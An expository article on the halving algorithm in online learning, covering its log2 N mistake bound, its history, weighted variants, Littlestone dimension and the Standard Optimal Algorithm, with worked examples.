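# The halving algorithm and mistake bounds when one expert is perfect

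## Predicting with advice from a pool of experts

The halving algorithm makes a series of yes-or-no predictions using advice from a pool of experts, at least one of whom is always right, though the learner doesn't know which. The learner follows the majority of the remaining experts and, each time the right answer is revealed, drops every expert who got it wrong. With N experts, the learner makes at most log2 N mistakes however long the series runs, so with 1,024 experts it makes at most ten. The algorithm belongs to online learning, a branch of machine learning theory in which the learner has to predict from the start and gets information one answer at a time, without a separate training period.

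### One round of the game

Theorists call the advisers experts, though they need not be competent. Blum and Sharma's lecture slides *Online learning* (2025) describe an expert as "someone with an opinion". The learner is the algorithm that receives the experts' advice and then makes its own prediction.

1. Each expert i announces a prediction a_i(t), which is 0 or 1.
2. The learner, having heard all N predictions, makes its own prediction p(t), also 0 or 1.
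3. The right answer y(t) comes out, and both the learner and the experts see it.
4. If p(t) differs from y(t), the learner's count of mistakes goes up by one.

In the *COS 511* lecture notes, Schapire and Bradley (2006) illustrate prediction with expert advice using four investment experts who say each morning whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall. On the first day, three say up and one says down; the learner says up, and the index rises. On the second day, the experts split two against two, the learner says down, and the index rises again, so the learner and the two experts who said down each make a mistake. By the end, the experts have made 37, 12, 62 and 51 mistakes, and the learner has made 17.

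The score is the number of wrong predictions, so a mistake on the day of a crash counts as much as one on a quiet day.

### Why the theory assumes an adversary

Statistical learning theory usually assumes that examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Past examples are then representative of future ones, so a learner can easily choose among experts by watching them for a while and keeping the one with the best record. In online learning, theorists drop this assumption and instead imagine an adversary who knows how the learner works and picks both the advice and the answers to cause as many mistakes as the rules allow.

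The adversary is a way to prove bounds that hold for every sequence of answers. Such bounds also hold when the answers come from a fixed distribution, drift over the years, or react to the learner's earlier predictions. The experts can react to earlier rounds too, because standard theorems about expert advice do not require them to be fixed in advance. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) therefore applies these theorems to experts whose predictions depend on the inputs of earlier rounds.

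Littlestone (1988) pointed out in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* that a worst-case bound does not show how early the mistakes will come. The adversary can repeat one easy question any number of times before asking something new. A learner that will make at most ten mistakes may therefore make the tenth in round ten or in round ten million, and a long run without mistakes is no evidence that they are over.

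### Why some assumption about the pool is necessary

No learner can do well against an unconstrained adversary. If the learner follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out each prediction and announce the opposite, forcing T mistakes in T rounds. The experts' advice does not help, because the adversary also chooses the advice and can make every expert wrong at once. Predicting at random does not help either, because the adversary can decide each answer by a fair coin toss independent of the advice, and any learner then expects to be wrong in half of the rounds.

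Some assumption must link the correct answers to the experts' advice. The strongest is that the pool contains a perfect expert, which theorists also call the realizable setting. It requires that for at least one expert i, a_i(t) = y(t) in every round t. The learner knows that such an expert exists but not which one it is, and the perfect expert may disagree with all the others.

The assumption places no restrictions on the other N − 1 experts. They may guess at random, copy one another, or collude, for example by giving good advice for a thousand rounds to build up a record and then all misleading the learner in the same round.

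The adversary can wait until the end of the game to choose the perfect expert. In Littlestone's proofs, the adversary contradicts the learner for as long as it can, then picks any candidate that fits all the answers as the true one. Waiting gives the adversary no extra power against a learner with a fixed rule, since it could have simulated the whole game beforehand and chosen the perfect expert then.

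The assumption that one expert is perfect limits when the adversary can contradict the learner. The surviving experts are those who have made no mistake so far. The adversary can give an answer only if at least one survivor has predicted it, because otherwise the pool would have no perfect expert left. Once all the survivors agree, the adversary has to give the answer they predict, and a learner that follows them makes no mistake in that round. With two experts, the learner has to guess the first time they disagree, and the adversary makes the guess wrong. Only one survivor remains after that, and the learner makes no further mistakes by following it.

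The assumption that one expert is perfect is strong, but a weaker kind of guarantee does not require it. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) distinguish absolute results, which rely on particular assumptions about the input, from relative results, which express the learner's mistakes as a function of the experts' mistakes. A relative result holds for any pool, but it is of little use if every expert is bad.

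### Mistake bounds, regret, feedback and chance

A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions a learner can make over any sequence the assumptions allow. Kakade, in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*, defines the quantity being bounded as a maximum over every possible truth, game length and order of questions, so the bound does not depend on the number of rounds. A learner could, for example, follow one surviving expert until that expert errs, then switch to another. Each mistake removes at least one expert but never the perfect one, so with N experts this learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes. The halving algorithm has a much smaller bound when N is large. Neither bound measures how much computation the learner needs.

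Regret measures the learner against the best expert in hindsight. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the formula for a learner that picks one expert A(t) in each round and suffers that expert's loss:

R(T) = Σ ℓ(t, A(t)) − min over a of Σ ℓ(t, a)

Both sums run over rounds 1 to T, and ℓ(t, a) is the loss of expert a in round t. When the loss counts mistakes, the regret is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best expert. In the stock-market example, the regret is 17 − 12 = 5. If the pool contains a perfect expert, the second term is zero, so the regret equals the number of mistakes. Otherwise the two can differ widely. For example, a learner with a regret of 5 has made 405 mistakes if the best expert made 400.

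Under full feedback, the learner sees the correct answer after every round, whatever it predicted, so it can check every expert's prediction and not only the advice it followed. A weather forecaster has full feedback because they see the weather regardless of what they forecast. A lender does not, because it never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. In Littlestone's version of the game, the learner is told only whether its own prediction was correct, but this is still full feedback because there are two possible answers and the learner can infer the correct one.

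A deterministic learner always makes the same prediction after the same history, while a randomized learner may toss a coin. When two surviving experts disagree, an adversary can always make a deterministic learner wrong if it sides with the lower-numbered expert every time. A randomized learner that tosses a fair coin is wrong with probability one half, provided that the adversary has to settle the answer before the coin lands. Theorists therefore usually bound the expected number of mistakes for randomized learners. The log2 N bound is for a deterministic learner and holds with certainty as long as there is a perfect expert.

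### People, programs and hypotheses

Since the theory makes no statistical assumptions, anything that outputs a 0 or a 1 each round can serve as an expert. Schapire and Bradley give as examples people, fixed functions, a computer model run with various parameter settings, and other learning algorithms.

When each expert is a fixed function, the game becomes a model of learning from evidence. Suppose there are N hypotheses about how some part of the world works, each of which gives a yes or a no to every question x. In each round a question arrives, expert i's advice is h_i(x), the learner predicts, and then the learner sees the correct answer. The pool contains a perfect expert if one of the N hypotheses is true, or at least agrees with the truth on every question that comes up. The surviving experts are the hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far, a set that researchers call the version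 space.

Blum and Sharma use the example of a device that fails when it gets too hot. Temperatures run from 0 to 15, and under hypothesis a, the device works at temperatures up to and including a. One of the sixteen hypotheses is true. If the device works at temperature 9, the nine hypotheses that put the limit at 8 or lower are ruled out, leaving seven. Hypotheses are eliminated in the same way as the investment experts, even though they are not people.

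Conversely, any N experts can be represented as a class of N hypotheses. The question in each round is the list of the experts' N predictions, and hypothesis i returns the i-th entry. Littlestone and Warmuth set up their game this way, with a "master algorithm" that receives the pool's predictions as its input. An expert can change strategy halfway through because this changes only the list, not the hypothesis that reads it.

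A mistake bound proved for arbitrary experts also holds for any finite set of hypotheses of the same size. A particular set can be easier to learn than the bound suggests, since its members may never disagree in the patterns that cause the most mistakes. The perfect-expert assumption, which for human advisers concerns someone's competence, means for hypotheses that whoever chose the set included the true one.

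### Where the model came from

Statisticians and game theorists, among them David Blackwell, James Hannan and Herbert Robbins, studied repeated decisions against arbitrary sequences as early as the 1950s. The majority vote over surviving hypotheses came out of a different field, the theory of computable functions, and out of Riga. Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), in *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, asked how to predict the next value of an unknown function from its earlier values, given a list that contains the function. (The second name also appears as Freivalds.)

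Their result was more general than the textbook halving algorithm because it applied to an infinite list of functions. *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, a later survey by Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, describes the method. Each function receives a prior weight, its share of trust before any evidence, and the weights sum to one. For each possible next value, the strategy adds up the weights of the functions that fit the data so far and predict that value. It then predicts the value with the largest total. With suitable weights, if the n-th function on the list is the true one, the strategy makes at most about log2 n errors, plus terms that grow much more slowly.

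The finite version was known in Latvia well before it reached the English-language literature. Podnieks (1981), in *Prediction of the next value of a function*, states that for n functions, predicting by a vote among those that fit the values so far gives at most log2 n errors, and credits the result to Bārzdiņš. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, had already proved that strategies with so few errors on an infinite list of functions can need computation time that grows doubly exponentially, as 2^(2^(cm)) for the m-th prediction, where c is a constant.

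The idea entered machine learning through two papers in the 1988 volume of *Machine Learning*. Littlestone's main subject was a fast algorithm for problems with many irrelevant attributes, and the majority vote was a benchmark for what a learner could achieve with unlimited computation. Littlestone named the halving algorithm but traced the idea to Barzdin and Freivald, Tom Mitchell's 1982 work on version spaces, and Dana Angluin.

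Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, had arrived at the same majority vote in a different setting, where the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and a teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. If the learner always proposes the majority view of the remaining hypotheses, about log2 N proposals suffice, whereas trying the hypotheses one by one could take N − 1. Angluin also calls this a special case of the 1972 result. Maass and Turán later credited the basic model to all three sources, which seems the fairest account.

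The pool of experts in its present form comes mostly from Littlestone and Warmuth, whose work on it first appeared in 1989 and was published in a journal in 1994. They let the members of the pool be arbitrary prediction algorithms instead of fixed functions, and they dropped the requirement that one of them be perfect. They did so because if every member errs at least once, the halving algorithm eventually eliminates the whole pool, leaving no members to vote. Instead of eliminating members that erred, they gradually reduced their voting weight.

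## How the halving algorithm works and why it makes at most log2 N mistakes

### Following one surviving expert

With N experts, a learner that follows one survivor at a time can make all N − 1 mistakes its bound allows. Suppose that expert N always predicts 0 and is always right, while every other expert i predicts 1 in round i and 0 in all other rounds. A learner that follows the lowest-numbered survivor follows expert i in round i, so it is wrong every time until only expert N remains. With 1,024 experts, it makes 1,023 mistakes in the first 1,023 rounds, even though all but one of the experts are right in each of those rounds.

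This learner does badly because each of its mistakes may remove only one expert. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in the lecture notes *Online Learning*, improves the rule by picking a surviving expert at random in every round. If a fraction a of the survivors is right in a round, the learner errs with probability 1 − a, and a fraction a of the survivors remains. Rounds with a high risk of a mistake therefore also remove many experts. Because 1 − a is never more than ln(1/a), and the product of these fractions over all rounds cannot fall below 1/N, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln N. For 1,024 experts this bound is about 6.9, and the expected number for the pool described above is about 6.5.

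The ln N figure is an average over the learner's own random draws, and it holds only if the answers do not depend on those draws. A learner with bad luck can make many more mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz then removes the randomness by always predicting the answer that a random survivor would be more likely to give, which is the answer most survivors support. The resulting method is the halving algorithm.

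### The algorithm step by step

1. Before the first round, the learner lists all N experts as survivors.
2. In each round, it counts how many survivors predict 1 and how many predict 0.
3. It predicts the answer with more votes. If the vote is tied, it may predict either.
4. When the right answer comes out, it strikes every survivor that predicted the other answer off the list.
5. It uses the shortened list in the next round.

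The learner ignores any advice from experts that are off the list. Each surviving expert has one vote, and all of them have perfect records, so their past predictions give no basis for ranking them. The bound holds however the learner breaks ties. Schapire and Bradley have it predict 0, while Abernethy and Shang (2013), in *Course Overview and Intro to Online Learning*, have it predict 1.

Halving makes at most one mistake in the pool where following one survivor led to N − 1 mistakes. The majority is right in every round until two experts remain, and the learner then makes a mistake only if it breaks the tie the wrong way.

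### The proof

Let M be the number of mistakes the learner has made so far and S the number of survivors. At the start, S = N.

When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the survivors made it too, because the learner sided with the larger group or with one of two equal groups. The learner removes all the survivors that were wrong, so S falls by at least half. In a round without a mistake, S never rises. After M mistakes, S is therefore at most N/2^M.

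The perfect expert never predicts the wrong answer, so it always stays on the list and S is at least 1. Putting the two facts together gives

1 ≤ S ≤ N/2^M

It follows that 2^M ≤ N, so M ≤ log2 N. Since M is a whole number, the limit is log2 N rounded down, which is how Podnieks (1981) writes it. The argument does not depend on the number of rounds or on how the questions and the wrong advice arise.

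Littlestone noted that the bound also holds if the learner removes experts from its list only after its own mistakes. Some experts on the list will then have erred, but the proof requires only that the perfect expert is on the list and that the learner sides with at least half of the list.

Zhang (2019), in *Online classification*, proves the bound by tracking log2 S, where S is the number of survivors. It starts at log2 N, never rises, and never falls below zero. Each mistake lowers it by at least 1, so the algorithm makes at most log2 N mistakes. The same reasoning works for the learner that follows one survivor, with S in place of log2 S. Each mistake lowers S by at least 1, and S can fall only from N to 1, so that learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes.

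Tracking the logarithm also gives a slightly stronger bound: the learner makes at most log2 N minus the final value of log2 S mistakes. If K experts are perfect instead of one, S never drops below K, so the bound becomes log2(N/K). Abernethy and Shang set this as an exercise. With 1,024 experts of whom 128 are perfect, the learner makes at most three mistakes, and it does not need K as an input.

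### How slowly the bound grows

| Experts in the pool (N) | log2 N | Most mistakes with halving | Most mistakes when following one survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 19 | 999,999 |

Doubling the pool adds only one mistake to the bound. For example, someone who doubts that a pool of 1,024 experts includes a perfect one can add another 1,024, which raises the bound from 10 mistakes to 11, however bad the new experts are.

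Abernethy and Shang apply the bound to sports rankings. K teams have a fixed but unknown order of strength, the stronger team wins every match, and the learner predicts the winners. Each possible ranking acts as an expert, so the pool has K! experts (K × (K − 1) × … × 1). Twenty teams have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings and 190 different pairings, but the learner makes at most 61 mistakes, no matter how many matches are played.

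Halving can make log2 N mistakes when N is a power of two, if the survivors split evenly every time they disagree and the learner always breaks the tie the wrong way. For some sets of hypotheses a smaller number is possible, although the gap may be small. For hypotheses that say yes exactly on some interval of the points 1 to m, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) reports that the bound, rounded down, is one above the optimum for 62,063 of the 99,999 values of m below 100,000, and never more than one above it.

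The halving algorithm makes fewer mistakes on average than in the worst case. Podnieks (1981) averaged its mistakes over N hypotheses, taking each in turn as the true one and keeping the questions in the same order. The average is at most half of log2 N, which is five mistakes for 1,024 hypotheses. On each question, the learner errs only if the true hypothesis is in the group it voted against, and that group contains at most half of the surviving hypotheses. Treating this average as the expected number of mistakes assumes that all the hypotheses are equally likely to be true, which the worst-case bound does not require.

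### A game with eight experts

In the game below, expert 7 is perfect, and the learner predicts 1 in a tie. The second column covers only experts still on the list.

| Round | Survivors' votes | Learner predicts | Right answer | Survivors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts 1 to 5 say 1; experts 6, 7 and 8 say 0 | 1 | 0 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | Experts 6 and 7 say 1; expert 8 says 0 | 1 | 1 | 6, 7 |
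| 3 | Expert 6 says 1; expert 7 says 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

In round 1, the majority of five to three is wrong, so the learner makes a mistake and removes five experts. In round 2, the majority of two to one is right, so the learner removes one expert without making a mistake. In round 3, the learner has to guess between two experts with identical records and guesses wrong. From then on it follows expert 7 and is always right. It makes two mistakes in total, which is within the bound of log2 8 = 3.

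Zhang's way of counting shows why there was no third mistake. The logarithm of the number of survivors starts at 3 and falls by 1.42 in round 1, 0.58 in round 2 and 1 in round 3. The first mistake required a fall of only 1, and the fall in round 2 came without a mistake. To force three mistakes, the adversary would have had to make each one lower the logarithm by exactly 1, splitting the survivors four to four, then two to two, then one to one.

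The learner that follows the lowest-numbered survivor would also have made two mistakes in this game, one with expert 1 and one with expert 6. A learner that happened to start with expert 7 would have made none. Halving does not beat other rules in every game, but with eight experts it makes at most three mistakes, while following one survivor can lead to seven.

### Starting with unequal trust

Equal votes make sense if the learner has no reason to prefer one expert to another. If it does have a reason, it can count the votes by prior weight, as Barzdiņš and Freivald did, and still strike off every expert that errs. If the perfect expert has prior weight w, the learner makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes:

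M ≤ log2(1/w)

Freivalds and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last mistake. The perfect expert, whose weight is w, supported the right answer, so that answer had a weight of at least w. The learner chose the wrong answer, which must have had at least as much weight, so the remaining experts had a total weight of at least 2w before that mistake. All of them had been right at the previous mistake, when the wrong answer again had at least as much weight as the right one, so the total before that mistake was at least 4w. Repeating this for all M mistakes gives an initial total of at least 2^M × w. The weights add up to one, so 2^M × w ≤ 1, which means M ≤ log2(1/w).

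With equal weights, w = 1/N and the bound is log2 N again. A perfect expert with a quarter of the weight limits the learner to two mistakes, and one with a millionth of the weight limits it to 19. If the perfect expert has no weight, there is no guarantee. The bound holds for any choice of weights, so they do not have to be accurate probabilities. A poor choice affects the bound only by making w small.

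The learner can favour one expert without increasing its worst-case number of mistakes. Suppose it gives one of 1,024 experts slightly more than half of the weight and divides the rest equally among the others. It then follows the favourite until the favourite errs. If the favourite is perfect, the learner makes no mistakes. Otherwise, it makes one mistake by following the favourite and at most nine more with the remaining 1,023 experts, for a total of at most ten, which is the same worst case as with equal weights.

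Littlestone and Warmuth worked out how far this can go. Suppose the learner wants to make at most M_1 mistakes if expert 1 is perfect, at most M_2 if expert 2 is perfect, and so on. Suitable weights exist whenever

2^(−M_1) + 2^(−M_2) + … + 2^(−M_N) < 2

If the experts' advice can take every possible pattern, no deterministic learner can achieve a set of limits that breaks this condition. A limit of ten for each of 1,024 experts makes the sum equal to 1, which leaves room for a favourite. A limit of one mistake for each of three favourites already adds 1.5 to the sum. The limit for the other 1,021 experts must then rise from ten to eleven, so favouring those three allows one more mistake if the perfect expert is someone else.

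Unequal weights also let the learner handle an infinite list of experts, which cannot all have the same positive weight. For example, Littlestone and Warmuth give the n-th expert a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights add up to one, and the learner makes at most one mistake if the first expert is perfect and at most 19 if the thousandth is. Barzdiņš and Freivald's bound for infinite lists was about log2 n plus smaller terms, and the condition above explains the smaller terms. If a learner could always stay within log2 n plus a constant c, the sum in that condition would be 2^(−c) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit.

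No computer can poll infinitely many experts, so Littlestone and Warmuth have the learner start with a few and add more after its mistakes. With the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), the learner starts with three experts and has 270,335 after ten mistakes. Adding experts this way raises the mistake bound by only one.

### More than two possible answers

The same method works when there are more than two possible answers, such as when the experts name the winner of a race. The learner predicts by plurality vote, choosing the answer with the most votes among the surviving experts even if fewer than half of them gave it, and then removes every expert who was wrong. The bound is still log2 N.

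Suppose twelve survivors split five, four and three among horses A, B and C. The learner predicts A, but B wins. Only the four experts who chose B survive, so the mistake removes eight. In general, when the learner is wrong, the experts who chose the right answer cannot outnumber those who chose the learner's answer, so every mistake still leaves at most half of the survivors.

The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, and Podnieks (1981) states it for functions whose values can be any natural number. The weighted version also holds for any number of answers, because the proof compares only the total weight of the experts who gave the right answer with the total weight of those who gave the answer the learner chose.

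Full feedback is essential here. If the learner is told only that A did not win, it can eliminate the five experts who chose A but has to keep the other seven, which is more than half. This problem cannot arise when there are only two possible answers. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) studies the difference between full feedback and this limited kind, and uses a more complicated vote for learners who are told only whether they were right.

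### When the mistakes come

The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen, so the learner may make all of them after a million correct predictions. Its error rate over T rounds is at most (log2 N)/T, which approaches zero as T grows, but even one mistake can cause an irreversible loss if it happens in the wrong round.

The number of surviving experts is a better guide to the learner's future mistakes than its number of correct predictions so far. A learner with S survivors can make at most log2 S more mistakes, so one with 600 survivors can make at most nine more, however many rounds it has played. The learner can calculate this bound at any time.

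The learner can also tell before it predicts whether it could make a mistake in the current round, because it can only be wrong when the surviving experts disagree. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) points out that when they all agree, the learner does not need to see the answer, since it would not remove any expert from the list. But the learner cannot predict when the survivors will next disagree.

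Suppose 99 surviving experts predict 1 and one predicts 0. The learner predicts 1, but we can't conclude that a mistake is unlikely, because the one expert who disagrees may be the perfect one, and the assumptions give no probability for that. A mistake would eliminate the other 99 experts and leave only the perfect one, so the learner would make no more mistakes.

### Which expert is perfect

The learner may never find out which expert is perfect. Shalev-Shwartz gives the example of an environment that presents the same question in every round. Once the first answer is revealed, the learner always predicts correctly, but every expert that answers that question correctly stays on the list forever. If all the experts agree on it, the list never gets shorter.

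This does no harm as long as the questions stay the same, because the survivors all answer them correctly. But a long correct record does not prove that the learner has found the truth, because the survivors may disagree completely about questions that have not come up yet. The learner's prediction on such a question may be no better than a guess.

### What each round costs

To count the votes, the learner needs a prediction from every surviving expert. Littlestone and Warmuth note that computing time therefore limits the size of the pool much more than the number of mistakes does. Going from a thousand experts to a million adds about ten mistakes to the bound, but the first vote takes about a thousand times as much computation.

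In the ranking problem with 20 teams, the halving algorithm makes at most 61 mistakes, but a computer that checked a billion rankings per second would need about 77 years to count the votes for the first match one by one. Abernethy and Shang left open the challenge of finding a method that makes the same predictions in time polynomial in the number of teams and matches.

Theorists who only want to know how many mistakes are necessary can ignore the running time and use halving as a step in a proof. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) considers a case where the learner's first mistake reveals one of two unknown numbers that define the target function. This leaves 2^r candidates for some r, and running halving over them adds at most r mistakes.

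Anyone who wants to run the algorithm on a large pool has to avoid listing its members. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025), which is about learning certain divisions of a network's nodes into two groups, calls the running time the main downside of halving. It uses Winnow instead, the fast algorithm that was the main subject of Littlestone's 1988 paper. Winnow works there because a short list of simple either-or conditions can describe each division. Winnow comes close to the halving bound in polynomial time, but it depends on that structure, whereas halving works for any finite pool.

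## When fewer than log2 N mistakes are possible

If the experts may give any advice, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the halving algorithm. A learner can do better if it knows beforehand that the experts' predictions follow some pattern, or if it can toss coins that the adversary does not see.

### Why arbitrary advice costs log2 N mistakes

The adversary can force log2 N mistakes, rounded down. In each round, it splits the surviving experts as evenly as possible, with one group predicting 1 and the other predicting 0. After the learner predicts, the adversary announces the opposite answer. The learner is wrong, but about half of the survivors were right and stay in the pool. The adversary can repeat this until only one expert is left, and that expert has been right in every round.

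With 1,024 experts, the adversary can write out all the advice before the game starts. It numbers the experts from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. Each expert predicts the first digit of its number in round 1, the second in round 2, and so on. Every possible sequence of ten answers then matches exactly one expert. If the learner predicts 0 ten times, the adversary answers 1 ten times, and expert 1,023 is perfect because its digits are all ones. The adversary can force any deterministic learner to make ten mistakes in the first ten rounds this way, and the learner's predictions determine which expert is perfect.

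Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that arbitrary experts are the hardest pool of any given size, because a set of N hypotheses may not allow every pattern of advice.

### Many hypotheses, one mistake

Suppose exactly one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty, and in each round the learner has to predict whether a particular part is the faulty one. There are 1,024 hypotheses, called singletons, each of which predicts yes for one part and no for all the others. A learner that predicts no until the right answer is yes makes at most one mistake, even if the machine has a million parts.

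The halving algorithm also makes at most one mistake here, as Littlestone noted. Whichever part comes up, at most one surviving hypothesis predicts yes, so the majority vote is no while at least three survive. If that prediction is wrong, only one hypothesis remains. The adversary cannot split the vote evenly until only two hypotheses are left.

For singletons, then, the log2 N bound is much too high, but the algorithm itself does as well as possible. In other pools the algorithm makes avoidable mistakes. Littlestone constructed one with nine hypotheses and eight questions:

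- Hypotheses 1 to 5 are singletons, each giving yes to a different one of questions 1 to 5 and no to everything else.
- Hypotheses 6 to 9 all give no to questions 1 to 5 and yes to question 6. On questions 7 and 8, they cover all four combinations of yes and no.

The adversary starts with question 6. Five hypotheses give no and four give yes, so the halving algorithm predicts no, and the adversary answers yes. The four remaining hypotheses allow any combination of answers to questions 7 and 8, so the adversary can force two more mistakes, for a total of three. A learner that predicts yes to question 6 can limit the total to two. If that prediction is wrong, only the five singletons remain, and the learner makes at most one more mistake. If it is right, the other four hypotheses remain, and the learner makes at most two mistakes.

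The halving algorithm makes more mistakes than necessary here because it compares groups of hypotheses only by size, and the larger group is the easier one to learn. The gap between its mistakes and the best learner's can grow without limit. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* includes a proof that when a learner faces several unrelated pools at once, the smallest total number of mistakes it can guarantee is the sum of the smallest numbers for each pool. Ten separate copies of Littlestone's pool give 9^10 combined hypotheses, about 3.5 billion. The best learner makes at most 20 mistakes on them, but the adversary can force the halving algorithm to make 30 by asking the same three questions in each copy.

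### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

To find the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee for a particular pool, Littlestone represented the adversary's strategy as a tree. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) define a mistake tree in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. Each branching point holds a question and has two edges leading down, one for each answer. Each path from top to bottom ends at a hypothesis that gives exactly the answers along that path. All paths have the same length, which is the depth of the tree.

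With the sixteen hypotheses about the device that fails when it gets too hot, the question at the top of the tree is whether the device works at temperature 8. The answer is yes under hypotheses 8 to 15 and no under hypotheses 0 to 7. The next question is about temperature 12 after a yes and temperature 4 after a no, and each further question halves the remaining range. After four questions, one hypothesis remains on every path, so the tree has depth 4.

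A tree of depth d lets the adversary force d mistakes. The adversary asks the question at the top, announces the opposite of whatever the learner predicts, follows the edge for that answer, and asks the next question. The learner is wrong d times in a row, and the hypothesis at the end of the path fits all the answers.

The Littlestone dimension of a pool is the depth of its deepest mistake tree. It can never exceed log2 N, because a tree of depth d has 2^d endpoints, each of which needs a different hypothesis. For a finite pool, the dimension can also be worked out from smaller pools. Let V be a set of hypotheses, and let V_0(x) and V_1(x) be the members that answer question x with 0 and 1. If V has only one member, its dimension L(V) is 0. Otherwise

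L(V) = 1 + max over x of min( L(V_0(x)), L(V_1(x)) )

where x runs over the questions on which the members of V disagree. The adversary chooses the question, which accounts for the maximum, and the learner's prediction determines which set survives a mistake, which accounts for the minimum. For singletons, one of the two sets always has a single member and dimension 0, so the whole pool has dimension 1.

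### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm keeps and shortens its list of survivors in the same way as the halving algorithm, but it compares dimensions instead of counting votes:

1. When question x arrives, the learner divides the surviving hypotheses into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1.
2. It works out the Littlestone dimension of each group, with −1 for an empty group.
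3. It predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If they are equal, it may predict either.

According to the lecture slides *Machine Learning Theory*, which are based on Avrim Blum's notes, a mistake under halving removes the larger group, while a mistake under the optimal algorithm removes the group that would have led to more mistakes later.

The algorithm never makes more mistakes than the pool's Littlestone dimension. Suppose the survivors have dimension d and split into two groups over question x. If both groups had dimension d, the adversary could put x at the top of a new tree, with a tree of depth d below each answer, and the survivors would have dimension d + 1. At least one group therefore has dimension d − 1 or less. The learner predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension, so each mistake lowers the survivors' dimension by at least one. Once the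 dimension reaches 0, the survivors agree on every question and the learner makes no further mistakes.

The adversary can force as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more, so this dimension is the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner. In the nine-hypothesis pool, the five singletons together have dimension 1 and the other four hypotheses together have dimension 2, so the algorithm predicts yes to question 6.

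This improvement can require much more computation, because computing a dimension is harder than counting votes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* reports that the best known general method takes quasi-polynomial time, somewhat more than polynomial, in the size of a full table of the hypotheses' answers. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, even a good approximation takes nearly as long. A learner can avoid this computation by using only a procedure that finds a hypothesis consistent with the evidence, but it may then make at least 3^d mistakes for a pool of dimension d.

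The learner with the smallest worst case also does not always make the fewest mistakes on ordinary data. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* compares an optimal learner, which has the best possible mistake bound, with a simpler one. The simpler learner predicts no until it finds a point inside the interval, then searches for the two ends separately, and its worst case is at most one mistake higher. With 4,095 points, the optimal learner makes at most 22 mistakes. But when the intervals and the order of the points were random, the optimal learner averaged 10.96 mistakes and the simpler learner averaged 8.04.

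### Singletons, thresholds and infinite pools

The hypotheses about the overheating device are called thresholds because each one's prediction changes at a single point on a scale. A pool of N thresholds has dimension log2 N, rounded down, so the halving algorithm is optimal for it. With 1,024 hypotheses, the algorithm can make ten mistakes if they are thresholds but only one if they are singletons.

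The difference arises because the adversary can always ask about a temperature that divides the remaining thresholds about evenly, whatever the earlier answers were, but has no such question for singletons.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of a pool's complexity in statistical learning theory, is 1 for both singletons and thresholds, so it does not show this difference. It is the largest number of questions on which the pool contains every possible pattern of answers. Littlestone proved that it is never larger than the best mistake bound, and used thresholds to show that it can be far smaller. When examples come independently from a fixed distribution, the two pools are about equally easy to learn. Thresholds become hard when an adversary chooses each question in response to the earlier ones.

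The proof for the Standard Optimal Algorithm does not use the number of hypotheses, so it also covers infinite pools. If the machine had infinitely many parts, a majority vote over the hypotheses would not make sense, but the dimension would still be 1 and predicting no would still lead to at most one mistake.

*Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) gives an argument that yields infinite pools of higher dimension. Suppose each hypothesis labels the points of one plane through the origin of three-dimensional space yes and all other points no. The learner predicts yes only for points it can reach by adding and scaling points already known to be in the plane. At the start, that is only the origin. Its first mistake reveals a line in the plane, and its second reveals the whole plane, so it never makes a third. The pool is infinite but has dimension 2.

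An infinite pool of thresholds can have infinite dimension. If the device's limit can be any real number between 0 and 15, the adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining range and declaring the learner wrong, so no learner has a mistake bound. Restricting temperatures and limits to whole hundredths of a degree leaves 1,501 hypotheses, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

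### Tossing coins

In the standard model, a randomized learner chooses a probability p of predicting 1, and the adversary may know p. The learner errs with probability p if the answer is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. When the vote is even, the learner can set p = 1/2 and make half a mistake on average, instead of the full mistake that an adversary can force on a deterministic learner.

If the adversary could see the current coin toss before choosing the answer, it could choose the opposite of the learner's prediction and again force log2 N mistakes. Seeing earlier tosses does not help the adversary if the learner's next probability depends only on which experts have made no mistakes and what they predict.

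The simplest randomized rule, following a random survivor, can come close to its limit of ln N expected mistakes even in a very easy pool. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, analyse it on singletons, experts that each say yes to exactly one input, when the right answer is always no. With N survivors, the chance of following the one that says yes is 1/N, then 1/(N − 1), and so on down to 1/2. When N is large, these chances add up to only about 0.4 less than ln N, although a deterministic learner can guarantee making at most one mistake.

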